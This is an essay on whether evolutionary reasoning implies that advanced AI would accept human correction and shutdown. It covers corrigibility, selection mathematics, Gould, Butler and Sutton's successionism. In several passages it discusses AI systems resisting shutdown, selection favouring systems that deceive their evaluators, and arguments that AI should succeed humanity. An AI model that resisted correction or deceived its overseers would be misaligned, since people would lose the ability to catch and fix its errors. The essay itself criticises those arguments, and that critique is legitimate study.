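# Whether Evolution Implies That Advanced AI Would Defer to Humans

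## What the question asks, and how selection works

The question is whether AI systems that match or surpass people in ability would still follow human instructions, accept correction and let people switch them off. Arguments about this often draw on evolution, which seems reasonable because natural selection produced every mind that existed before computers, but they reach opposite conclusions.

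The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that machines have no reason to develop a drive to dominate, because they didn't evolve by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare AI development to the domestication of animals, which people breed for docility, and doubt that market competition will produce selfish machines. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects that it will. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. The novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would rule the world and treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs, and some later writers saw such a handover as the next stage of evolutionary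 progress. According to the instrumental convergence argument, very different goals all give a system reasons to survive and gain resources, so it might resist shutdown whether or not natural selection shaped it.

Some of this disagreement is about biology. Some of it is about what a machine that "serves us" would actually do.

### What deference is

From here on, deference means accepting human instruction, correction and shutdown even when able to resist. The ability to resist matters most in this definition. A desk lamp goes dark when someone flips the switch, but it isn't deferring, because it can't do otherwise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the hard case, a superintelligent agent that defers, as one that accepts constraints it could overcome.

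Researchers usually call the property corrigibility, and their standard definition goes back to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. As Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates it, a corrigible agent

- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- does not stop people from pressing it;
- does not try to press it itself, or cause anyone else to;
- builds only successors and helpers that also respect shutdown;
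- otherwise gets on with its assigned goal.

The requirement about successors makes evolution relevant, because it means a system has to pass on its deference.

Deference is different from benevolence (wishing humans well), harmlessness (doing no damage) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though it is easily confused with them. Suppose an AI system runs a town's waterworks, and the engineers suspect a fault and order it to stop. The system's readings correctly show that nothing is wrong and that stopping will leave a hospital without clean water for a day. A deferring system reports this but stops if the engineers insist, even though stopping does harm. A benevolent system that does not defer keeps the pumps running, which is better for the patients. A sycophantic system praises the engineers' decision but may or may not stop.

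People would want deference because engineers cannot easily tell a system with correct readings from one with a broken sensor or bad aims. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives roughly this reason for ranking support for human oversight above ethical conduct in general. Training is unreliable, so a model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and people need to be able to catch that. The company therefore asks the model to respect oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. A reader's comment under the post *Claude's new constitution* raises the worry that a model trained to care about the greater good may conclude that the greater good requires getting round its overseers.

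Nayebi analyzes a one-round game in which an AI can act at once, wait for a human to approve or reject its proposal, or switch itself off. He proves that some strategies satisfy the shutdown criteria but leave the human worse off on average, while others violate the criteria but benefit the human on average. For example, a human who approves everything will approve harmful proposals too, and a system that disables its off-switch may happen to do something useful. Nayebi also shows that a system built to his own design yields a net benefit, provided that the human reliably switches it off whenever shutdown has the better expected outcome and that shutdown does no harm on average.

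The question doesn't specify which humans an AI would defer to. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Even legitimate authority is a limited safeguard. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that whoever may correct a system can also redirect it from broadly useful goals to private ones. That problem concerns human institutions more than machines. Evolution might help answer a narrower question, whether deferring systems would become more or less common.

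### Lewontin's three conditions

Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin boiled the requirements down to three, which in his later wording come to this:

- **Variation.** Members of the population differ from one another.
- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
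- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, originally required that fitness itself be heritable, where fitness is the number of copies or offspring a variant tends to leave in a given environment. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is too strict, because the trait must be heritable but the reproductive advantage it brings need not be. Suppose tall individuals have more children than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects how many children anyone has.

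The three conditions don't mention genes, cells or even life. Lewontin stressed that they specify no mechanism of inheritance and don't require competition for scarce resources. For example, if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection is occurring.

His best illustration is an experiment with molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme and raw materials needed to copy them. Copying errors produced mutants, and some mutants copied faster than the original under certain conditions. One of them resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Without it, both doubled every minute. If equal numbers of the two copied freely for 41 minutes with the chemical present,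 the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to one. Without the chemical, their numbers would stay equal. The chemical is a selection pressure, meaning any feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more copies than others. Calling one molecule fitter is therefore meaningful only when the contents of the tube are specified.

Hendrycks applies the same three conditions to AI agents and finds that they hold. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that a typical AI model is monolithic and does not produce heritable variation by itself. That is true of a single model, but a population of AI systems varies because many developers build and modify them. Boudry and Friederich make the better objection that the conditions are minimal, and a process can satisfy them while looking very little like evolution in nature. AI companies borrow from one another,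 so lines of descent mix, and engineers make planned changes that are larger than those in natural evolution.

Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and within biology he sees no theoretically important difference between natural selection and selection by breeders. Selection still operates on planned variation, though it may explain less of the result because the planner's choices explain some of it. But he does not count culling alone as evolution in the full sense. If a company retires half its models and nobody ever builds on the rest, the mix of models has changed, but they have not evolved in that sense.

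So selection clearly applies to AI, but we can't tell from that which traits will spread.

### The Price equation

To see why, it helps to write selection down. George Price, a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later took up evolutionary theory in London, found a very general way to do so. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, with a bar for the average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

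Here z is the trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies a variant leaves divided by the population average. The selection part, Cov(w, z), measures how much the trait and fitness vary together. If bearers of the trait leave more copies than average, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads. In the remaining term, Δz without the bar is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E takes the average, giving more weight to parents with many offspring. This transmission part covers everything that changes between parent and copy.

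In a hypothetical population of 100 AI systems, 60 defer to humans. In one environment, people prefer systems that accept correction, so every 10 deferring systems produce 12 in the next generation, a copying rate of 1.2. The other 40 systems have a rate of 1, so their number stays the same. In another environment, deferring systems have a rate of 1, while those that don't defer have a rate of 1.3, perhaps because they finish jobs without stopping to ask.

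| | Deferring | Not deferring | Total | Share deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| After copying at 1.2 and 1.0 | 72 | 40 | 112 | 64.3% |
| After copying at 1.0 and 1.3 | 60 | 52 | 112 | 53.6% |

The equation gives the same result. If each system scores 1 when it defers and 0 when it does not, the average score is the share of systems that defer. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance equals the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference between the two groups' copying rates, divided by the average rate. When people favour deference, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 / 1.12, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. In the other environment, the difference in rates is −0.3, which gives a loss of 6.4 points.

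The two populations started out identical, and all three of Lewontin's conditions held in both. Only the copying rates differed, and they determined whether deference became more or less common. Selection by itself does not favor or oppose deference. A claim that evolution will make AI obedient or rebellious is therefore a claim about copying rates, and it needs evidence about what people or machines will copy. Boudry likewise writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

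So far every copy has matched its parent, so the transmission term has been zero. Suppose instead that one in ten copies of a deferring system loses the trait, say because customers retrain it for their own purposes. In the favourable environment, 72 deferring copies become 64.8 on average, and their share falls to 57.9% even though selection favoured deference. This is why the requirement that corrigible agents build corrigible successors matters.

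Transmission could matter far more for AI than for animals. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own descendants, which may have little in common with their parents. People control fitness in this model by deciding which designs receive computing power, but they do not control which designs each system proposes. Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time without further assumptions. He also shows that if both real ability and deceiving human evaluators add to a system's fitness, selection will favour both. The table's copying rate of 1.2 for "systems that accept correction" may therefore be the rate for systems that appear to accept correction.

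Gardner describes the Price equation as a definition of selection, a way to split a change into parts, and says that predictions need a more specific model. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) adds that the equation's most abstract form lacks the information to follow a population through several rounds. Looking further ahead requires assumptions, for example that copying rates stay fixed and copies stay faithful. Under those assumptions, ten rounds would take the deferring share from 60% to about 90% in the favourable environment and to about 10% in the other. But copying rates can change, because buyers change their minds, regulators step in, and the systems themselves may come to influence who copies what.

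### Where selection enters the making of an AI

A modern AI model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of human writing and has it predict the next fragment of text. The program then nudges each parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction, a procedure called gradient descent.

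Developers then train the network on feedback. People or other AI models judge its answers, and further adjustments make the preferred kind more likely. Developers now look to this stage, called post-training, for a growing share of their improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. It is also the stage where a company can most directly try to instil deference. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to create practice material and to rank responses.

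Then the developer releases the model. Other companies use it to build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Users adopt or ignore these agents, and the developer eventually withdraws the model in favour of a newer one.

Something like selection happens at two places in this sequence: among parameter settings during training, and among finished models and agents afterwards.

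During training, settings that score well persist and settings that score badly are replaced, a process that is mathematically very close to natural selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives one formula that covers both. In a population, the formula describes how the average trait changes as some variants outgrow others. When the population's spread shrinks towards a single point, the same formula describes step-by-step updates to one set of parameters, with the slope of performance replacing differences in fitness. But Frank states explicitly that the formula is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to produce the particular drives that evolution gave to animals. Also, no variant leaves copies in a single training run. *Multi-Agent Risks from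 Advanced AI* (2025) instead likens gradient descent to the development of one organism, and reserves the comparison with evolution for what happens when developers, consumers and regulators use, ban or copy whole models.

That later process fits Lewontin's conditions more literally. Models differ, and some spread much further than others. Heredity takes several forms: a developer can copy parameters exactly, reuse data and code in the next model, or train on what an earlier model wrote. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* describes Claude producing training data and ranking responses, both of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points to competition between developers as what drives the copying and warns of a "survival of the most addictive".

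A small experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives some idea of how selection among agents can work. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a repeated game in which each could gain by being selfish but all did better by cooperating, and let later generations inherit the successful strategies. Agents built on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Those built on GPT-4 began near 70% and declined, and those built on Gemini often fell below 60%. The models are old now, and cooperating with other agents is different from deferring to people. Still, all three groups played the same game, so the outcome depended on the model the agents were built on as well as on the selection pressure.

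Neither process measures deference directly. Raters and customers can tell immediately whether they like an answer, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that human preferences can reinforce sycophancy. Most customers never find out whether the system would accept shutdown if it could resist.

The two processes can also work against each other. Lewontin describes a mould, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle inside the cells displaces the normal kind as it multiplies. Selection among particles favours the mutant, but a mould with only mutant particles dies, so selection among moulds favours the normal kind, and the mixture persists. Similarly, a developer could train all its models to accept correction while its customers keep renewing the ones that interrupt them least.

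## Whether evolution has an end point or a favoured species

Neither term of the Price equation represents an end point or the rank of a species, but many arguments about AI and evolution assume that evolution is heading toward an end point. Some people conclude that humans are evolution's highest point and any later minds will serve them, while others conclude that machines are the next step and humans should give way.

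Both camps picture a ladder and disagree only about who stands on the top rung. The ladder is much older than evolutionary theory.

### The ladder before and after Darwin

Aristotle ranked animals by their degree of perfection, and wrote in the *Politics* that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans. Medieval Christian thinkers built this into the great chain of being, which ran from God down through angels, humans, animals and plants to stones. Higher beings had a claim to the service of lower ones. A believer who met a mind far abler than any human would have to place it above humans, somewhere near the angels, and it would then have a claim to human service.

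The chain was static until 1809, when the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that living things move up it over the generations. He argued that they have an inherent tendency to become more complex, while local circumstances divert them from a straight path. He thought simple creatures still exist because new ones keep arising from lifeless matter and start at the bottom.

In 1857, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that progress is a law of the whole universe. He held that stars, animals, languages and industries all develop from the uniform to the varied, and he called progress "a beneficent necessity". The phrase combines a prediction that progress will happen with a judgment that it will be good. Some recent writing about AI combines the two in the same way.

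Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, argued that evolution has an end point. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he described complexity and consciousness rising together from matter through life to human thought, then converging on a point of union that he called Omega.

Darwin's theory doesn't require evolution to have an end point or a favoured species. Selection adapts a population to its environment, and a change of environment can cancel the advantage, as it did for Spiegelman's mutant RNA once the chemical was gone. Darwin didn't always write that way, though. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould quotes a line near the end of *On the Origin of Species* saying that all bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection". Gould attributes the line to Victorian social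 preference.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Boudry and Friederich trace many early forecasts of machine rule to the view of evolution as a ladder, in which natural selection drives life towards ever greater intelligence and artificial minds come next. Their first example is Samuel Butler's forecast, though Butler also had a better argument.

Butler read the *Origin* soon after he arrived in New Zealand and, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, published an anonymous dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper in 1862. The next year he sent the same paper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machines as a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever. Butler traces watches back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He calls the little bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe a vestigial organ, left over from a flat base that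 kept the hot bowl from marking the table. He argues that people are breeding their own successors and will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat humans kindly, because the machines would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

This argument again relies partly on the idea of evolution as a ladder. On this view, machines have advanced much faster than animals, so their supremacy is "simply a question of time". A footnote adds that human selection acts faster than natural selection but makes mistakes, while nature never does in the long run.

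Butler observed that usefulness to people does among machines what natural selection does among plants and animals. People keep building the machines that serve them best, and each improvement leaves more people tending machines and fewer able to do without them. In this account, humans lose control because they come to depend on machines they chose for good service, even if no machine ever disobeys them. The argument doesn't require evolution to rank species from lower to higher, and it gives a reason not to treat good service as proof that the people served are still in charge.

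Butler called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this, because much of the letter is a joke.

### Complexity without a drive upward

Life began with single cells, followed by the first animals, then fish, mammals and humans, so the fossil record seems to show progress. Gould accepts this sequence but denies that anything drove it.

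He starts from the fact that the first living things were about as simple as living things can be, a lower limit he calls the "left wall" of complexity. A lineage next to the wall has almost no room to become simpler, so if its complexity changes much, it must increase. The maximum complexity among living things will therefore tend to rise over time, even if no lineage is biased towards complexity.

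A toy calculation illustrates this. Sixteen lineages start at level 0, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 0, where the other half stay.

| Steps | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
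| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

The record and average levels both rise, even though the rule is the same for moves up and down. The minimum level always has at least as many lineages as any other. An observer at level 4 who looked only at its own ancestors would see an unbroken rise.

This matches Gould's (1995) account of real life in *The Pattern of Life's History*. Bacteria were the most common form of life at the start and still are. Life stayed almost entirely single-celled for five-sixths of its history, which would be odd if complexity were a general advantage. Gould adds that much of evolution makes bodies simpler. Parasites, for instance, often lose organs that a host makes unnecessary, and they do very well.

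The lower limit on complexity can't explain a rise in lineages that start far above it, so those lineages can be used to test whether evolution favours complexity. Gould cites two early studies, by Daniel McShea on the backbones of mammals and by George Boyajian on the seams in the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of the squid. Neither found a tendency towards complexity. Gould admitted that two studies are not many, and later evidence is more mixed. In 2008 Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills reported that several separate groups of crustaceans had evolved more specialised limbs. So selection may well push some lineages towards complexity for long periods. But Gould's argument shows that we can't infer that evolution pushes every lineage towards complexity just because the most complex organisms have become more complex.

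### Replaying the tape

Gould thought that evolution had no predictable outcome. He argued that humans exist because of thousands of linked events, any of which could have gone differently. If an asteroid had missed the Earth 65 million years ago, dinosaurs would probably still dominate and mammals would still be insignificant. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes his best-known thought experiment, in which he imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He wrote that any replay would lead down "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

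The microbiologist Richard Lenski came close to replaying evolutionary history with bacteria, although nobody can do this with animals. In February 1988 he started 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* from a single genotype. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes how each population lives in an identical flask, where glucose limits growth. Every day researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh liquid. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, they freeze the remainder so that they can later revive bacteria from earlier generations.

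*What is adaptation by natural selection?* puts the typical gain in fitness across the 12 populations at about 70% over 50,000 generations, with differences of only a few percentage points between populations. But the populations diverged in other ways. Half of them evolved much higher mutation rates. One population split into two lineages that have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations, because one is better at eating glucose and the other at eating the acetate that the bacteria excrete.

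The biggest surprise came at about generation 31,000, when one population began to grow on citrate. The liquid had always contained plenty of it, but *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate when oxygen is present. The citrate users took over most of their flask and then diversified. After 30 years, no other population had begun to grow on citrate, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

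The ability to use citrate could have come from a single rare mutation, equally likely in any flask on any day, or the population's earlier history could have made it more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by thawing cells frozen at different times and letting them evolve again. They saw no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. By generation 20,000, the population had acquired some mutation that made evolving citrate use far more likely.

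*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that "contingency" can mean either that an event was improbable or that it depended on an earlier one. The replays are evidence mainly for dependence. Leon and colleagues add that the population also had to keep its potential for the change until competition among the bacteria had eased.

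In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question whether the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's flasks shows how hard it is to evolve. Their own group had selected directly for the trait and in 2016 reported 46 independent citrate-using mutants, which arose in as few as 12 to 100 generations. That is a fair challenge to the view that the trait is nearly impossible to evolve, but it doesn't undermine the replay experiments, which compared cells from different dates under the same conditions. Together, the experiments suggest that a trait that rarely evolves under weak selection can evolve routinely under strong selection. Whether evolution is predictable therefore depends on the environment, the lineage and the trait. Anyone could have predicted that Lenski's bacteria would get better at living in his flasks, but the fitness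 figures alone would not have been enough to predict how else they would change.

### Convergence and the hard steps

Gould's main opponent was Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied many of the same Cambrian fossils. He stressed convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens and a retina, though their last common ancestor had no such eye. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris extends the case to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of single-celled life, separately evolved a rotating motor that drives a whip-like tail, as well as similar ways of living in extreme heat and salt. If separate lineages repeatedly evolve similar features, rerunning evolution might produce more familiar forms of life than Gould expected.

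Convergence works best as evidence when a feature has evolved many times. Intelligence sufficient to build telescopes has evolved only once on Earth, so biologists and astronomers use the timing of its appearance to argue about how likely it was to evolve.

The physicist Brandon Carter calls a step in evolution "hard" if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he contrasts the view that intelligent life appears wherever it can with the view that it must first pass one or more hard steps, and is therefore very rare. Suppose the second view is right, and intelligence requires n steps that each typically take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Almost no planet completes them all. On the few that do, the steps fall roughly at random within the habitable period, so on average they divide it into n + 1 equal parts, the last of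 which is the time left after intelligence appears. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion. If so, about 1 billion of its 5.5 billion years remain, which suggests four or five hard steps, close to the number in Carter's title.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain the timing differently, suggesting that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, the early Earth was unfit for humans and for some of the forms of life that had to come first, and each step followed when the environment allowed it. Gould had mentioned one such barrier, a shortage of oxygen, as a possible reason why animals took three billion years to appear. When the paper came out in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills said that the steps "may not have been hard or unlikely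 in the available time", in a comment reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*.

The evidence doesn't yet decide between them. Anyone able to join the argument would live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets or on one in a trillion. Signs of life elsewhere would help a great deal.

Even if Conway Morris and Mills are right that intelligence evolves on most planets that stay habitable for long enough, this would be a tendency, which is much weaker than an end point. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and many island birds have since lost it. Nobody concludes that evolution was aiming at flight, or that walking animals owe birds anything. If intelligence is like flight, species will often evolve it and sometimes lose it, and having it does not entitle them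 to anything.

That is enough to refute the argument that later minds will serve humans because humans are the summit of evolution. Even if humans were the summit, their rank would not make other minds serve them, and neither would having arrived first or being the cleverest so far. Dogs and wheat serve people because people controlled which ones reproduced. Species also serve each other where both benefit, and in the major transitions of evolution, such as the origin of many-celled bodies, formerly separate units came to reproduce as one. Each of these has a cause that one can look for in the case of AI.

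### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The opposite camp now has a name, successionism, and several prominent members. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward. He laid out a four-step case for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from 2025:

1. Humanity has no government or organisation with a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
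2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is more or less inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion.

None of the argument's steps is about biology, so even if Gould were right about everything, that would not refute it. A reply has to address the steps themselves.

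The first step is true, but the argument depends on a stronger claim, that nobody will be able to hold AI back. States with no common government agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they have largely done so. They also agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept making them. AI is far more profitable than either, so a lasting agreement would be hard to reach and harder to police, which makes restraint unlikely but not impossible.

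In the second step, Sutton assumes more than his argument needs, because developers already train neural networks without understanding how they work. The third step seems plausible to most people on both sides. Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI will turn selfish, but they still think it would be foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass the human brain, given its limited speed and memory.

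The argument depends most on its fourth step, and the best support for that step is the human record. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, which they attribute to human intelligence, especially collective intelligence. They also cite what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem, which is that the survival of gorillas now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent relative. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google was less convinced when he debated Sutton in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that he said history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems too generous to humans, whose hunting probably helped wipe out many large animals. It also doesn't fully address the gorilla problem, since gorillas lost control of their future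 without going extinct.

A better objection is that the step treats having power and having it for oneself as the same thing. A fund manager may be far better with money than a client and control all of the client's money, but still be legally required to return it on request. The dispute about deference is over whether anything could similarly ensure that a superintelligence gives up power when asked. If a superintelligence would defer, it could run most of the economy and people could still correct it or switch it off. In his fourth step, Sutton assumes that it wouldn't defer, or wouldn't for long. He may be right, but he gives no separate argument for this assumption.

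The conclusion is also very broad, since "augmented humans" could mean people with better memories who still have children and vote. Someone could accept that some kind of succession is inevitable and still care a great deal about what form it takes.

### Whether anyone should welcome it

Sutton does care about how people feel about it, and he has a separate case for being glad. He gave Patel several reasons.

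One argument is that building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds. It would be, but people can value that success and still want to keep control of AI, just as a physicist can be proud of understanding nuclear fission and still want someone to keep control of the bombs.

Sutton then asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. He sees four great stages: stars, planets, life, and now designed entities. He says that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds will understand their own workings and be able to change them at will. This is the ladder again, with designed minds at the top, and it has the same fault. Gould complained that textbooks present a jellyfish, a trilobite, a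 fish, a dinosaur and a human as a series, when they are distantly related animals chosen because they seem to lead to us. Sutton chose his stages in the same way. Most stars, as far as anyone knows, have led to nothing that designs anything. The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp than he suggests, because the people who train today's models don't understand them the way an engineer understands a bridge. Patel raised this worry, describing AIs as "entities we don't fully understand".

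Sutton said that humans can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same appeal earlier, calling future machines our "mind children" in a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Patel replied to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Being someone's descendant doesn't make a person good. Patel added that most parents don't plan their children's careers but do try to teach them honesty and decency, which he thought was a reasonable aim for AI.

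Sutton also thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a person in Russia before the revolution could be right that the tsar was governing badly and still want to know what would replace him.

Sutton also doubts that being here first entitles humans, one species on one planet, to control the long-term future. In the 2023 debate he went further and said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. That is a serious point if AIs can suffer or have interests of their own, and evolution gives no reason to dismiss it. Yet he also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which would rule out a succession that most people would refuse. This is hard to reconcile with his advice, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, that "we should not resist" a succession that might "displace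 us from existence".

#### From "is" to "ought"

Sutton sometimes moves directly from predicting advanced AI to welcoming it. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February 2026 talk, he suggests seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and says that, if so, people should embrace it with courage and pride.

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what is the case don't by themselves establish what ought to be. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who defended Darwin, applied this to evolution in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He said that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and that evolution may explain how our good and bad tendencies arose but gives no reason to prefer the good ones. Huxley suspected that the phrase "survival of the fittest" misleads people because "fittest" sounds like "best". He remarked that if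 the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought society should resist the evolutionary process instead of imitating it.

The inevitability of an outcome is not a reason to be proud of it either. If something will happen whatever anyone does, resisting it may be pointless, and that is a reason to be resigned to it. Death is inevitable, for example, but few people think doctors should celebrate it for that reason.

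A successionist can make the argument valid by adding a value, for example that whatever is most intelligent matters most, and the premise that AI will be the most intelligent. The conclusion then depends on that value, which has to be defended on ethical grounds because the history of life can't support it. The online writer known as Beff Jezos, a founder of a movement for faster technological progress, tries to derive the value from physics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he argues that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, and that people should help bring them about. But a forest fire also releases a great deal of energy, and anyone who thinks some ways of using energy are better than others is relying on something besides thermodynamics.

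#### Taking one's own side

Some successionists accuse their opponents of bad ethics in return. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" during a 2015 argument about AI, meaning someone prejudiced in favour of their own species. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, members of the movement think AIs could become our moral superiors. The market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them.

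The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who come to know humans well and decide the universe would be better without them. Williams thought that a human who joined the aliens because their reasoning looked impartial would have misunderstood something, and that the right question to ask such a person is "Which side are you on?" People may care especially about their own families without believing that their families are objectively the best, and he thought loyalty to humanity could work the same way.

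This seems right, but it has limits. Loyalty to one's family doesn't permit cruelty to the neighbours, so loyalty to humanity wouldn't excuse mistreating AIs that can suffer. It also gives humans a reason to keep control but gives an AI no reason to let them, and an AI that reasoned as Williams did might side with other AIs.

Kulveit has a different explanation of why successionism appeals to people. He argues that people who build AI while believing it is dangerous are under strain, and that seeing themselves as heroes of cosmic progress relieves it. That may be true of some of them but, as Kulveit acknowledges, it doesn't show that they are wrong. His direct objections are more useful. He considers it defensible to claim that some handover might one day be desirable, perhaps after a wiser humanity has thought about it for a long time. But he says successionists tend to move from this to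 claiming that whatever handover competition produces will be good.

### What unguided evolution could remove

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had attacked that second claim in 2004, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He asked what would happen if future minds could copy themselves and competed without any overall control. He thought the result could be a rich and technologically advanced civilisation that contains nothing of value.

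He described two ways this could happen. In the first, minds hand over one mental task after another to specialised modules that do it better. If some of those tasks are what make a mind conscious, and the modules are not conscious, competition could gradually produce a world of enormous economic activity with nobody to experience it. In the second, minds stay conscious but give up whatever doesn't help them compete. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, sport and conversation, and Bostrom suggested that such habits may have spread partly because they were hard-to-fake displays of health and talent. Once minds can prove their abilities with less effort, they no longer need these displays to compete.

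A small difference in growth rates, if it lasts, can leave one group far larger than another. Suppose that two equally large groups of minds live on their investments. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on music and grows by 9%. The musical group is about 29% of the total after 100 years and about 1% after 500. This can happen without anyone attacking the group, and even if its members are happier throughout.

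The calculation assumes fixed growth rates and no interference, and either assumption could be wrong. The reinvestors might come to like music, or the musicians might prove more inventive. Bostrom claimed only that the outcome is possible, and his premises about consciousness are guesses. But the possibility is enough to refute the view that the winner of an evolutionary contest must be worth having. Butler's serene machines and Faggella's worthy successor would have to win the contest before they could inherit anything, and it isn't obvious that being serene or worthy would help them win.

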